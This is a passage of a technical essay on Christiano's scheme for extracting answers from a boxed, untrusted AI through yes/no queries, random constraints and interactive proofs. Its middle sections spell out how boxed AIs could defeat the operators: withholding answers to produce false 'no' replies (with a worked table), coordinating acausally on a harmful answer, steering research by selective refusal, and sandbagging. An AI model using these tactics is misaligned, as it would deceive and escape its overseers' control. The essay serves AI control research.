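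The constraints do not have to be completely random. As Bun notes, a completely random rule for which n-bit strings survive k constraints would take k × 2^n bits to write down, because it needs a separate entry for every string. A parity constraint takes n + 1 coin tosses. Even that is too many for the longest answers, because a trillion constraints on a trillion-bit string would take about 10^24 tosses. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998), in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, describe a more compact family. In its simplest pairwise independent form, the operators pick two random n-bit strings, a and b, and compute a + bx for an answer x in a finite field, a number system in which n-bit strings can be added and multiplied. The k constraints require the first k bits of the result to be 0. For a trillion-bit answer, a and b take up 250 gigabytes in total.

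### Why the operators have to ask for k

Valiant and Vazirani could not ask anyone how many constraints to use, so in Bun's presentation the procedure guesses the number, k, from n possible values. The guess is right about one time in n, which reduces the guaranteed chance of success from 1/8 to 1/(8n), or one in eight million for a million-bit answer.

Dell, Kabanets and colleagues (2013), in *Is Valiant-Vazirani's isolation probability improvable?*, found strong evidence that no efficient procedure can do much better without asking questions. They proved that such a procedure could succeed more than two thirds of the time only if circuits of moderate size could solve every problem in NP, which complexity theorists do not expect. They also showed that the success rate can't exceed a constant multiple of 1/n for a natural class of procedures that ignore the details of the problem.

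Christiano's operators avoid this limit because they can use the AI's replies to find k. Programs that estimate how many solutions a formula has depend on the same search. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) notes that earlier programs tried one number of constraints after another. Calls to the solver were their slowest step, and the number of calls grew in proportion to the number of variables. The thesis presents an algorithm, ApproxMC2, in which the number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

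### Eighty questions for a trillion bits

The post estimates that the second procedure would take about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion. A trillion is slightly less than 2^40, so repeatedly halving the range finds the length in about 40 questions. The number of constraints also lies between zero and about a trillion, so finding it takes about 40 more. The estimate is therefore right for the two searches, but step 4, a few new draws and the final request would add perhaps a few dozen questions.

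At ten minutes each, 80 questions take a little over 13 hours. Prefix search would need two trillion questions for the same proof, which would take about 38 million years.

A reader objected in the comments that so few replies could not identify the first proof in dictionary order. Eighty yes/no replies can distinguish at most 2^80 cases, and there are vastly more strings of a trillion bits. Christiano agreed that the method doesn't find the first proof and said that it finds a random one. The 80 replies determine only how long the answer is and how many constraints to use. The last step then produces all trillion bits of the answer at once.

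That last step is riskier than anything in prefix search, where the checker never releases more than one bit per run. The operators could avoid it by using yes/no questions to read the only surviving answer. For each position, they would ask whether any surviving answer has a 1 there, and then whether any has a 0. If exactly one answer survives, every position gets one "yes" and one "no", and the replies give that answer's bits. If two or more survive, at least one position gets "yes" twice. No question depends on the reply to another, so the operators can ask them all at once. Doing this for every possible k takes about 2n² questions and no earlier search, in line with what Kawachi and colleagues found for asking everything at once. If the operators already know k, they need only 2n questions.

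### Drawing a certificate uniformly at random

Pairwise independence limits the bias toward any one valid answer, though it doesn't guarantee that every valid answer is equally likely to be the only survivor. Suppose the operators fix k so that Np is between 1/4 and 1/2, and draw new constraints until exactly one answer survives. On each draw, a given answer is the only survivor with probability at most p, and the chance of exactly one survivor is at least Np − (Np)², which is at least Np/2. Each valid answer is therefore selected with probability at most 2/N, twice its probability under a uniform draw. If one valid answer in a thousand is harmful, the risk of selecting a harmful one is at most 0.2%. In the terms of Taylor's bound, t is at most 2.

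Prefix search can also pick a valid answer at random, with each equally likely, if it chooses each bit in proportion to the number of valid answers that continue with that bit. In the example set, two answers begin with 0 and one begins with 1, so the first bit should be 0 with probability 2/3. If it is 0, a fair coin decides the second bit, and each of the three answers has probability 1/3. Using a fair coin for the first bit as well would produce 1101 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

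Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) used this idea in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*. It requires counting the valid answers on each side of every branch. Yes/no questions of the usual kind can give only approximate counts, so the draw is *almost* uniform. An exactly uniform draw required replies to harder questions, of the form "is there a y such that every z passes this test?". A boxed AI would be of little use for these, because a checker given such a y would still have to try every z.

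Bellare and colleagues found a way to make the draw exactly uniform with ordinary NP questions. For n-bit answers, their procedure has four main steps:

1. Use a random function to sort the valid answers into cells, and ask whether any cell holds 2n² or more. If one does, try another function or a larger number of cells.
2. Once no cell is that full, pick a cell at random.
3. List the valid answers in that cell, using yes/no questions to find first how many there are and then each bit of each one.
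4. Pick a random number from 1 to 2n². If the list has an answer with that number, return it. If not, start again.

The fourth step corrects for some cells holding more answers than others. Picking a cell and then an answer from its list would favour answers in sparse cells. Drawing a number from a fixed range instead gives every valid answer the same chance, 1/(2n² × the number of cells). The procedure uses functions random enough that, at least 90% of the time, every cell holds at least n²/2 answers, and the fourth step then succeeds at least one time in four. If there are few valid answers, the procedure lists them all and picks one.

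This precision takes on the order of n² log n calls to a solver, according to Delannoy and Meel (2022) in *On Almost-Uniform Generation of SAT Solutions*. They also present a method that needs only about log n calls if the operators accept a fixed small departure from uniformity. With a limit of one hour per formula, their method handled all 562 test formulas. Jerrum and colleagues' method ran out of time on 544 of them, and Bellare and colleagues' did on all 562.

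Those counts don't carry over directly to an untrusted AI, because the solver returns a complete solution at each call. If people saw these solutions, the AI could freely choose which one to show them each time. Getting each solution through yes/no questions instead multiplies the number of calls by about n. A trusted program inside the box could avoid these extra calls by collecting the solutions, drawing one from the finished list and releasing only that. The order in which the AI supplied them would then not matter, provided the list was complete.

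For the operators' purposes, exact uniformity is worth little, because random constraints already keep the risk within twice that of a uniform draw.

### What protects the operators when many bits leave the box

Prefix search on a ten-million-bit proof sends at least ten million bits out of the box. The random method sends out just as much, most of it in a single message. People then read the result, and they cannot have considered all 2^10,000,000 possible strings beforehand. Both methods therefore violate two premises of the one-bit argument, which are that the operators destroy everything the AI produced and that they know in advance that every outcome is acceptable.

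The protection now comes from the AI not setting the bits. "Is there a valid answer that begins with 0?" has one true reply, which the specification determines before the AI starts. That reply determines the next question, which also has one true reply, and so on. In the example, a friendly AI and a hostile one would both spell out 0011, as long as both could find all three valid answers and neither withheld any. In the random method, the answer also depends on the operators' coins, which the AI doesn't control either.

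A narrow channel is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. An AI that freely controls twenty replies can choose among about a million outcomes, but it has no choice if every reply must be true, even if there are ten million of them. However, the checker confirms only "yes" replies, so the operators have to trust each "no", and prefix search can contain millions of those.

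## When the AI says no although it could say yes

Both procedures rely on the AI submitting a certificate whenever it can find one, but the checker can't enforce this. Withholding a certificate does little damage in the one-bit scheme, where the operators are prepared for a "no". In a long series of questions, each reply determines what the operators write down or ask next, so the AI can withhold certificates to produce a few false noes, which can let it choose the answer again.

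### False noes in a prefix search

When the valid answers are 0011, 0110 and 1101, an honest prefix search ends at 0011. If the first AI stays silent about answers that begin with 0, the search ends at 1101, even if all the later AIs are honest. If the first AI cooperates but the next one stays silent about answers that begin with 00, the search ends at 0110. One false "no" is enough to reach either of the other answers, so the AIs together have all 1.6 bits of free choice again.

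In general, to steer the search to a particular answer, the AI must give one false "no" at each position where that answer has a 1 but another valid answer with the same earlier bits has a 0.

Christiano's version also checks, after a "no", that some valid answer continues with a 1. This catches a false "no" only if no valid answer does. If 0011 were the only valid answer, a false "no" about 0 would be followed by a "no" about 1. The operators already know that a valid answer of length 4 exists, so they would know that an AI had failed to submit something. But if 1101 is also valid, the second reply is a true "yes", and the operators get the same replies as in an honest search where 1101 is the only valid answer. When a problem has just one valid answer, withholding can only make the search fail.

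A false "no" about length can give the AIs more answers to choose from. Suppose the shortest proof of a theorem is 5 million bits long, and the operators search for the length by repeatedly halving a range that goes up to 16,777,216 bits. They first ask one AI for a proof of at most 8,388,608 bits. If it stays silent and all the later AIs are honest, the operators will settle on 8,388,609 bits, because the AIs can pad a shorter proof with true but useless lines. The proof then has room for about 3.4 million bits that the theorem doesn't need.

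### False noes with random constraints

The random method is easier to subvert, because the checker releases a whole answer at the end. Suppose there are 2^20 valid answers. Each constraint halves the number left, so honest AIs can meet about 20 constraints. The operators have learned that 32 constraints leave nothing, and they keep halving the range. The AIs want them to stop at ten:

| Question | Valid answers left, on average | True reply | Reply the operators get |
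|---|---|---|---|
| Does any valid answer meet the first 16 constraints? | 16 | yes | no |
| The first 8? | 4,096 | yes | yes |
| The first 12? | 256 | yes | no |
| The first 10? | 1,024 | yes | yes |
| The first 11? | 512 | yes | no |
| Do two different valid answers meet the first 10? | 1,024 | yes | no |

About 1,024 answers satisfy the ten constraints, but the operators conclude that only one does. The AI that supplies the final message therefore has about 10 bits of free choice.

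This took four false noes. With six, the AIs could keep the operators from using any constraints, so all 20 bits would remain. The AIs would stay silent about 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 constraints, and then about the pair.

The number of false noes needed to remove every constraint grows very slowly as answers get longer. For a proof with a million free bits, about twenty are enough. Spelling out a message of that size through a prefix search would take about half a million false noes.

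An AI can do less if the operators know the right number of constraints from some other source. There is then usually at most one survivor, so the AI has nothing to choose from. But when a draw fails, the operators draw new constraints and try again, and the AI could stay silent until a harmful answer happens to survive. Let h be the share of valid answers that are harmful. If a draw leaves at most one survivor on average, a harmful answer survives it with probability at most h, which gives

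chance that refusing produces a harmful answer within r draws ≤ r × h.

If h is one in a thousand, the chance is at most 2.3% after r = 23 draws. An honest AI that can find whichever answer survives will almost always succeed within 23 draws, so the operators lose little by fixing that limit beforehand and giving up when they reach it. Without a limit, a dishonest AI can keep saying no until a draw suits it. A week of ten-minute draws comes to about a thousand, so r × h is about 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

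### Christiano's incentive argument

Christiano expected the reward and the punishment to prevent withholding. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* he reasons that an AI that wants its own reward more than any later outcome will submit any certificate it finds. The same is true of every AI in the series, so a "no" always means that the AI could not find a certificate.

Whether the AI says no when it could say yes depends on exactly what it wants. An AI that wants its reward button pressed as many times as possible might accept a punishment now, trusting that a later AI it had helped escape would press the button over and over. Christiano therefore requires an AI that cares most about which button is pressed *first*. An escaped AI could not reward it later for its help, because the first press would already have happened. In the comments he gave other goals that would work, such as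 producing a paperclip before the first "antipaperclip".

He also considered destroying all information about what each AI wanted, so that no later AI would know how to reward that AI. The only ways he could think of involved a quantum computer, and he called them completely impractical unless such AI was still very far off.

Christiano thought that giving an AI one of these simple goals was far easier than giving it human values. A commenter, DanArmak, replied that a boxed AI which becomes powerful by rewriting itself has to keep its goal through every rewrite. He thought this might be the hardest part of building a friendly AI. Christiano agreed that it was difficult, but thought a button-pressing goal would be easier to preserve than one that people can hardly describe.

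### Coordination without communication

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected that the AIs could cooperate with one another even if they had no contact. *Acausal trade*, a LessWrong article, traces the idea to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who considers only what its own choice causes will defect. But if the players are two copies of one program, each can work out that the other will reach the same decision, so both have a reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky meant his *timeless decision theory* for agents that reason this way. He added that the AIs would not need similar goals, as long as they could all do better by coordinating.

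They would also have to aim at the same answer. Yudkowsky suggested that they could find a Schelling point, an option that stands out so clearly that each party expects the others to choose it, even without communicating. For example, jsteinhardt suggested in the same discussion that each AI could commit to the first proof in dictionary order that contains some harmful message to humanity, and answer "no" whenever a "yes" would lead the operators to a different proof.

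Vladimir Nesov went further and argued that people should think of the AIs as making a single decision that settles all of their replies. If the AIs value control of the outside world at all, they will choose the replies that get it. Using a fresh AI for each question would then not protect the operators. It would only give them more AIs to threaten, and they could make an equally large threat to a single AI.

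The commenter jimrandomh defended Christiano by comparing the outcomes for two AIs that both have certificates, where staying silent counts as cooperation and submitting counts as defection. Both get their reward if both submit, and both get their punishment if both stay silent. Each prefers the first outcome, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and the AIs have nothing to gain from cooperating. An AI that puts its own reward ahead of everything else will not give it up for a share of the universe. He added the condition that the operators must commit to finishing the procedure whatever they predict the AIs will do.

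Christiano made the same reply to Yudkowsky. He also asked what it would mean for an AI to trade ten paperclips for ten human lives on behalf of another AI with different goals, when the two AIs have no common scale for their gains and losses.

The defence works only if the punishment outweighs everything else. A commenter, nshepperd, described AIs that want paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons, and that submit a proof only if it also helps to release a new AI serving a compromise among their goals. Each AI would get less of what it wants than if it controlled the world alone, but still some. Christiano conceded that if the AIs preferred this compromise to avoiding punishment, the scheme would be "manifestly" insecure. jimrandomh doubted that the preferences he was defending would hold in practice, because taking over the world might let an AI undo its punishment in some way that nobody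 had foreseen.

### Why Christiano gave up the scheme

Christiano first changed his mind about whether an AI with the right preferences would act on them as he expected. In an edit to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, he noted that his argument, in which the AI submits because submitting is better for it whatever else happens, resembled the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and lets you take one or both. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes seems to gain you $1,000 either way. But people who take only the closed box leave much richer, and Christiano thinks a rational agent would do the same.

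Christiano gave an example of how the reasoning might go wrong for an AI in a bottle. An AI that wants somebody to press its reward button might suspect that it is only a simulation, and that the real button will be pressed if and only if the simulated AI stays silent. It would then say nothing *because* it wanted the reward. Christiano knew of no way to prove that an AI would not think like this.

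A remark by cousin_it makes such suspicions harder to dismiss. The operators control what enters the box, but the AI may still form beliefs about what lies outside. It might infer from its own code that people run many boxed AIs, and cousin_it worried that it would then conspire with the others.

About two years after the post, Wei Dai raised a further difficulty about commitments that an AI makes before it knows its position. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* discusses a related puzzle, in which a bet pays you $10,000 if the millionth digit of pi is even and costs you $100 if it is odd. If you can't compute the digit, you should accept. But if you commit to the bet and then learn that the digit is odd, you may have to hand over $100 even though refusing would be better for you at that point.

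An untrusted AI starts out in a similar position. Until it has searched, it doesn't know whether a certificate exists. If none exists, the operators will punish it whatever it does. Wei Dai suggested that the AIs might commit to cooperating before any of them knew whether it would be a winner or a loser. An AI that later found a certificate might then withhold it to honour the deal. The losers would seem to gain nothing if they all cared only about which button was pressed first, because the winners couldn't reverse that. But the deal makes sense for any AI that a later one could still compensate.

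Christiano replied that he had learned a lot since writing the post and that the scheme did not work. He also said that he had not defined the problem precisely enough for anyone to settle it. Nobody in the discussion showed that the AIs would withhold their certificates.

The assumption that fails here is that the AI submits whenever it can, and its weakest part is the premise that the operators know what the AI wants most. Given the preferences Christiano stipulates, jimrandomh's comparison is a good reply to Yudkowsky and Nesov, although the simulation example shows that it isn't a proof. But people put an AI in a box because they don't know what it wants. If operators could install a goal, confirm that it outranked every other, and keep it stable in a system far more intelligent than they are, they would need a box much less. Yudkowsky similarly complained that what people can do once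 they can write down stable goals is a different topic from boxing. The rest of Christiano's scheme depends on facts about strings and programs, which people can check without knowing anything about the AI's motives.

If the stipulated preferences don't hold, the AI has an obvious reason to withhold a yes. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* sketches a way for many oracles, each limited to very short answers, to jointly produce the design of a harmful AI, which would take over and give them all the greatest possible reward. According to the piece, whether oracles would do this depends on how they make decisions, what they want and what precautions people take. As discussed in the comments, running only one oracle doesn't rule this out if that oracle can't be sure it is the only one.

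In a prefix search, the AIs may not need any unusual decision theory to coordinate. An AI may recognise from its question that the earlier replies form the start of a harmful answer. If it expects the finished answer to create a system that rewards everyone who contributed, ordinary reasoning about consequences gives it a reason to continue. Asking all the questions at once would hide the earlier replies, so the AIs would again have to coordinate by predicting one another.

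### Steering through unanswered questions

By withholding answers, an AI can also affect which problems people work on. Even if every "no" required a proof, the AI could withhold that too, and people would have to accept that it might have been unable to find one. People usually try something else after a failure, so the AI can steer them towards a plan it favours even if every answer it gives is correct and it never chooses between several valid answers.

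For example, suppose a team wants a new encryption method and has written specifications for ten families of design. The AI could meet all ten, but it knows that one family has a weakness that the specification doesn't cover. It gives a design only for that family. The team drops the other nine families, adopts the design and asks its next questions about how to build on it. The AI had no free choice within any single answer, but it had about 3.3 bits of choice over which of the ten to give.

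The team could write down all its questions before the first run and ask every one of them regardless of the replies, so that the AI can't influence the questions. The AI could still choose which ones to answer, so the team would also have to decide beforehand how to handle an incomplete set. The safest rule is to use the answers only if all of them arrive. The AI could still ruin the whole project by withholding an answer, but it couldn't choose which answers the team uses.

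This rule has serious drawbacks even with an honest AI. If the AI has a 95% chance of solving each of thirty problems, independently of the others, it solves all thirty only 21% of the time. Most research also can't follow a fixed list of questions, because people don't know what to ask until they have seen the earlier results. They could instead plan what to ask after each possible reply, but the AI can then choose a route through the plan, so the team has to consider where every route ends. Ten questions in a row, with two possible replies each, give up to 1,024 routes. A careful team might manage that many, but a long project would have far too many.

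The team could also give each question to several AIs. One certificate that passes the checker proves a "yes", even if the other AIs provide none. A solution stays hidden only if every AI that could find it withholds it. If five AIs each withheld a certificate half the time, independently, all five would do so about 3% of the time.

Yudkowsky and Nesov denied that the AIs would be independent. Another commenter, Alexei, thought that sufficiently similar AIs might all converge on the same malicious output. AIs with different designs and goals would be less likely to agree, but for the hardest problems there may be only one AI that can find a certificate. A weaker AI that people trust can expose a false "no" only on problems easy enough for it to solve.

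When the team discovers that an AI has withheld a "yes" it could have given, they can stop using that AI or try to make it more cooperative. But to tell a refusal from a failure, they need to know how hard the problem was for that AI. The team can create a problem whose true answer is "yes" by choosing an assignment and then constructing a long formula that it satisfies. This doesn't show how hard the problem is for the AI, which might honestly fail to find any satisfying assignment. An AI could also answer every problem that looks like a test and stay silent only on the few questions that matter to it.

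Tests on current models give little reason to think that people could reliably detect when an AI says no although it could say yes. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that testers could not reliably tell models trained to underperform from harmless ones. A sophisticated model could also evade a test based on the pattern of its answers, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026).

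## Proving that an answer is the canonical one

An AI can manipulate a prefix search because the operators have to accept every "no" without proof. If the AI had to prove each "no" as well as each "yes", its motives would matter much less. It could still stop the search by staying silent, but it couldn't make the search end at a different answer.

Suppose the valid answers are 0011, 0110 and 1101. A prefix search that ends at 0011 includes two noes, so the AI would have to prove that no valid answer begins with 000 and that none begins with 0010. The checker can check directly that 0011 is valid, so these two claims establish that it is the first valid answer of its length in dictionary order. A longer answer also needs one such claim for every 1 it contains, so a ten-million-bit proof with as many 1s as 0s needs about five million. The AI could also combine these into the single claim that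 no valid answer of the same length comes earlier in dictionary order.

### Why a "no" is hard to certify

Claims that nothing meets a condition belong to *coNP*, the mirror image of NP. A false claim in coNP has a short certificate that refutes it, but a true one may have no short certificate that confirms it. For example, if 0001 were a valid answer, it would refute the claim that no valid answer begins with 000. Confirming the claim seems to require evidence about every string that begins with 000. There are two such four-bit strings, but 2^999,997 if answers are a million bits long. All true claims in coNP would have short certificates only if NP and coNP were the same class, which complexity theorists doubt.

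Programs that solve logical formulas can still prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment. One common method, *resolution*, combines two brackets into a new one. For example, (P or Q) and (not P or Q) together imply Q, because P and "not P" cannot both be true. If the formula also contains (not Q), combining it with Q leaves an empty bracket, which no assignment can satisfy. A checker can follow these steps one by one, but there may be exponentially many. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) note in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* that resolution proofs for complex problems may take up petabytes.

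### Interactive proofs

A checker can confirm more claims if it asks random questions instead of reading a finished certificate. In an *interactive proof*, a weak *verifier* exchanges messages with a powerful, untrusted *prover*. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover can convince it of a false one, except with a small probability.

The verifier needs randomness to confirm any claim outside NP. If the prover could predict the verifier's questions, it could write down the whole exchange in advance, and that record would be an ordinary NP certificate.

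Graphs give a simple example of how random questions can prove a "no". A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose the AI claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, randomly shuffles the names of its points, and asks the AI which graph the shuffled version came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a capable AI can always tell. If they are, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so the AI has to guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

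Interactive proofs cover far more than coNP. The class IP contains the problems for which a "yes" has an interactive proof with a polynomial number of messages and a polynomial-time verifier. A theorem from around 1990, IP = PSPACE, shows that these are exactly the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every coNP problem is among them, because a program with little memory can try all the strings one at a time.

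### The sum-check protocol

The main tool behind this theorem is the *sum-check protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in 1990. A prover can use it to prove how many assignments satisfy a formula. Proving that the number is zero proves that the answer to "Is this formula satisfiable?" is "no".

The verifier first turns the formula into a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not p" becomes 1 − p, "p and q" becomes pq, and "p or q" becomes p + q − pq. The formula "x1 or x2" therefore becomes

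g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1x2.

This is 0 if both letters are false and 1 for the other three assignments, so adding up its four values gives 3, the number of satisfying assignments. A verifier could easily do this sum itself, but not the one for a formula with 300 letters. The protocol avoids the full sum by dealing with one letter at a time:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 3.
2. The prover adds up g over both values of x2, leaves x1 as an unknown X, and sends the result, X + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and checks that 1 + 2 = 3.
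3. The verifier picks a random number for x1, say r1 = 5. If X + 1 was correct, the values of g with x1 = 5 must add up to 6.
4. The prover sends g(5, X), which is 5 − 4X. The verifier again puts in 0 and 1 and checks that 5 + 1 = 6.
5. The verifier picks a random number for x2, say r2 = 3. According to the prover's last message, g(5, 3) should be 5 − 12 = −7. The verifier works out g(5, 3) itself, gets 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, and accepts.

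The verifier can catch a cheating prover because the polynomial has values even at points like 5, which aren't truth values. Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 0, meaning that the formula has no satisfying assignment. It can't send X + 1, because the values of that polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It has to send a different straight line, such as 1 − 2X, whose values add up to 0. Two different lines meet at most once, and these two meet at X = 0. Unless the verifier picks r1 = 0, the prover is left with another false claim. With r1 = 5, it has to defend a sum of −9 when the true sum is 6. The prover faces the same difficulty in the second round, and then the verifier computes g itself.

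In practice, the verifier does all the arithmetic in a finite field F, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime. Two different polynomials of degree d in one unknown agree in at most d places. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, gives the resulting bound for a polynomial whose degree in its i-th letter is d_i:

chance that a false claim passes ≤ (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / |F|.

Both degrees are 1 in the example, so with the prime 2^61 − 1 the chance that a false claim passes is less than one in a billion billion. For a formula with 300 letters and a thousand three-letter brackets, the degrees add up to at most 3,000. The prime then has to be larger than 2^300, because otherwise the number of assignments could be a nonzero multiple of the prime, which would look like zero. With a prime that large, a false claim passes with probability below 10^-86. The check takes 300 rounds, and the prover sends about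 a million bits in total.

The verifier has to keep each random number secret until the prover has sent its message. A prover that knew r1 would be 5 could send a false line that equals X + 1 at X = 5. Its later claims would then be true, and the verifier would accept the wrong sum. The operators therefore have to trust their source of randomness as much as they trust the checker.

### The IP-oracle

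An *IP-oracle* is a boxed AI that acts as the prover in such an exchange. The verifier is a trusted program inside the box. The AI and the verifier can exchange as many messages as the protocol needs, but only the verifier's conclusion leaves the box, at a time the operators have fixed. The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle is similar, except that its verifier only reads a certificate.

The operators can ask an IP-oracle for the shortest valid answer, with ties broken by dictionary order. Trusted software translates the statement "there is a valid answer that begins with 000" into a logical formula. The AI then has to supply either a certificate for "yes" or an interactive proof of "no". If it does neither, the verifier reports that it has no result, so the operators no longer mistake silence for a "no".

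The sum-check protocol protects the operators even if all the AIs in a series cooperate perfectly. Whatever the AIs want and however they make decisions, they can't make a false "no" likely to pass. The operators need to offer an incentive only to get the AI to answer at all.

An AI can still refuse, so the operators should release the answer only after the AI has proved every bit of it. The AI can then choose only between giving the canonical answer and giving nothing, which is at most one bit of free choice. If the operators instead read whatever part of a ten-million-bit answer they had when the AI stopped, the AI could choose among about ten million stopping points, or about 23 bits. Every fragment would be the beginning of the same answer, but a program cut off in the middle might do something that the whole program would not. Even if the operators wait for the whole proof, the AI could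 steer what people ask next by answering some questions and refusing others.

Interactive proofs slightly weaken the third premise of the one-bit argument, that a "yes" cannot be false, because a false claim can pass by luck. In the experiments by Couillard and colleagues, the chance of this was at most one in ten billion per proof. Over ten million proofs, the total risk would be at most 0.1%. Running each proof twice would reduce the total to at most one in ten trillion.

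### Pseudo-deterministic proofs

Complexity theorists have studied the same problem for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2017), Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden ask when a prover can convince a verifier that a valid answer is the canonical one. They build on pseudo-deterministic algorithms, which use randomness but almost always give the same answer to the same input. Gat and Goldwasser introduced these in 2011, and Huynh and Nordström arrived at the idea independently, according to *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* (2025).

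A search problem has a *pseudo-deterministic interactive proof* if there is a verifier, and one canonical answer s(x) for each input x that has a valid answer, such that:

- some prover gets the verifier to output s(x) with probability at least 2/3;
- whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs either s(x) or nothing with probability at least 2/3;
- if x has no valid answer, the verifier outputs nothing with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does.

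The 2/3 figure is only a convention. If the verifier repeats the exchange 301 times with new random questions and accepts a result only if most runs agree on it, the probability of a wrong output falls below one in ten million.

The second condition gives the operators the protection they want, because the prover can block the answer but can't otherwise influence it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using this protection against a dishonest authority that chooses public numbers for a cryptographic system. The authority might pick numbers for which it knows a *trapdoor*, a secret that lets it break the system. As with the string that an agent made with SHA-256, nobody else could recognise that the numbers had been selected. If the authority proved that its numbers were canonical, everyone would know that it had no choice about them.

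They also proved that a search problem has a pseudo-deterministic proof with a fixed number of rounds exactly when a fast program could assemble the canonical answer from the answers to yes/no questions, where both "yes" and "no" can be proved in a fixed number of rounds. One direction is simple, because a proof that establishes the whole answer also establishes whether each bit is 1 or 0.

### Proving the first way to match two graphs

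The main example is finding a way to match the points of two isomorphic graphs, and there may be many. If both graphs have ten points and a line between every pair, all 3,628,800 ways of matching the points are valid, so the AI has about 22 bits of free choice.

A smaller case shows how the protocol removes that choice. The first graph has points A, B and C, with lines A–B and B–C. The second has points 1, 2 and 3, with lines 2–1 and 1–3. B must match 1 because both are middle points, but A can match either 2 or 3. If the AI lists the matches for A, B and C in order, the two valid answers are 213 and 312, so 213 is canonical.

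An honest AI submits 213 and proves that A could not have been matched with 1. The verifier marks A in the first graph and 1 in the second. It then secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles the unmarked points, and asks which graph it picked. The AI can always tell, because the marked point has one line in the first graph and two in the second.

A dishonest AI that submits 312 also has to prove that A could not have been paired with 2. Both marked points are now ends, so the shuffled graphs look exactly alike and the AI can only guess. If the verifier repeats each test 20 times, the AI has about a one in a million chance of getting 312 accepted.

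In larger graphs, the verifier tests each possible partner for a point that comes earlier than its actual partner, while keeping the partners of the preceding points fixed. Graphs with 100 points need at most 4,950 different tests. The verifier can run them all at once, so the number of rounds doesn't grow with the size of the graphs. An honest prover only has to be able to solve graph isomorphism problems, including proving that two graphs are not isomorphic.

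### Why a fixed number of rounds is not enough

The hardest search problems in NP probably don't have a protocol with a fixed number of rounds. A problem is *NP-complete* if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Satisfying a logical formula is one example. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if any NP-complete problem had a pseudo-deterministic proof with a fixed number of rounds, the *polynomial hierarchy* would collapse to its third level.

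The polynomial hierarchy starts with questions such as "is there a y that passes?" and adds layers, as in "is there a y such that every z passes?". Complexity theorists expect each new layer to add some harder problems. A collapse to the third level would mean that layers beyond the third add none, which would be about as surprising as NP equaling coNP.

The proof shows how canonical answers would produce short certificates for a "no":

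1. Suppose a protocol with a fixed number of rounds picks one canonical assignment for every satisfiable formula. With enough repetition, the chance of error becomes so small that a single list of coin tosses works for every formula of a given length. If the verifier always uses that list, the prover's replies can serve as a certificate.
2. Take two formulas, give them separate letters, and join them with "or". If at least one is satisfiable, the canonical assignment for the joined formula satisfies at least one of the originals. Call the first formula the winner if the assignment satisfies it, and otherwise the second. An unsatisfiable formula can never win.
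3. Among the satisfiable formulas of a given length, at least one loses to half or more of the others. Put it on a list, set aside the formulas that beat it, and repeat with the rest. Since each step removes at least half of what remains, about 300 steps are enough for formulas of 300 bits. Every satisfiable formula is then either on the list or beats a formula on it.
4. To certify that another formula is unsatisfiable, show that it loses to every formula on the list. This takes about 300 short certificates.

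Hemaspaandra, Naik, Ogihara and Selman had shown in 1996 that a collapse would follow if a verifier without randomness could do this from a single message. Neither result depends on dictionary order, so the operators can't avoid the problem by finding a rule that makes it easier to prove an answer is canonical.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a prover can use the sum-check protocol to show that an answer to any NP problem is the first in dictionary order, as long as the number of rounds may grow with the problem. Two programs in the same box can exchange 300 messages in a moment, so the limit in practice is how much work the prover has to do between messages.

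### Problems where the proof is cheap

For some problems, proving that an answer is canonical takes little more work than finding an answer. In *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2020, first version 2019), Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden looked for proofs in which the prover must run in polynomial time and the verifier must finish faster than the best known method of solving the problem.

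One example is *linear programming*, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of variables, given limits on other such sums. Suppose x and y can't be negative, x + y can be at most 10, x can be at most 6, and the aim is to make x + y as large as possible. Many answers reach 10, including (0, 10), (3, 7) and (6, 4). If the canonical answer is the one of these with the largest x, it is (6, 4). The limit on x + y proves that no answer does better than 10, and the limit on x proves that x can't be larger than 6.

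Every linear program has a short proof of this kind, which comes from a second linear program, called its *dual*, with the same best value. For a problem with d variables and constraints, the verifier asks no random questions and takes on the order of d² steps, compared with about d^2.37 for the best known way of solving the problem.

For the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, the prover takes about n² steps and the verifier about n^1.5. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillion steps for the prover and a billion for the verifier, ignoring smaller factors. The prover has to show that no earlier triple works, which it does using a known method for writing short proofs that no such triple exists. Goemans and colleagues suggest that efficient proofs of nonexistence for other problems would lead to efficient canonical proofs for those problems.

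For some problems, people may not need a prover. *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* (2023) presents a fast randomised algorithm that almost always finds the same large prime of a given length each time it is run. This is proven for infinitely many lengths, but not for all. Where it works, anybody could find the prime themselves instead of trusting an authority to choose it.

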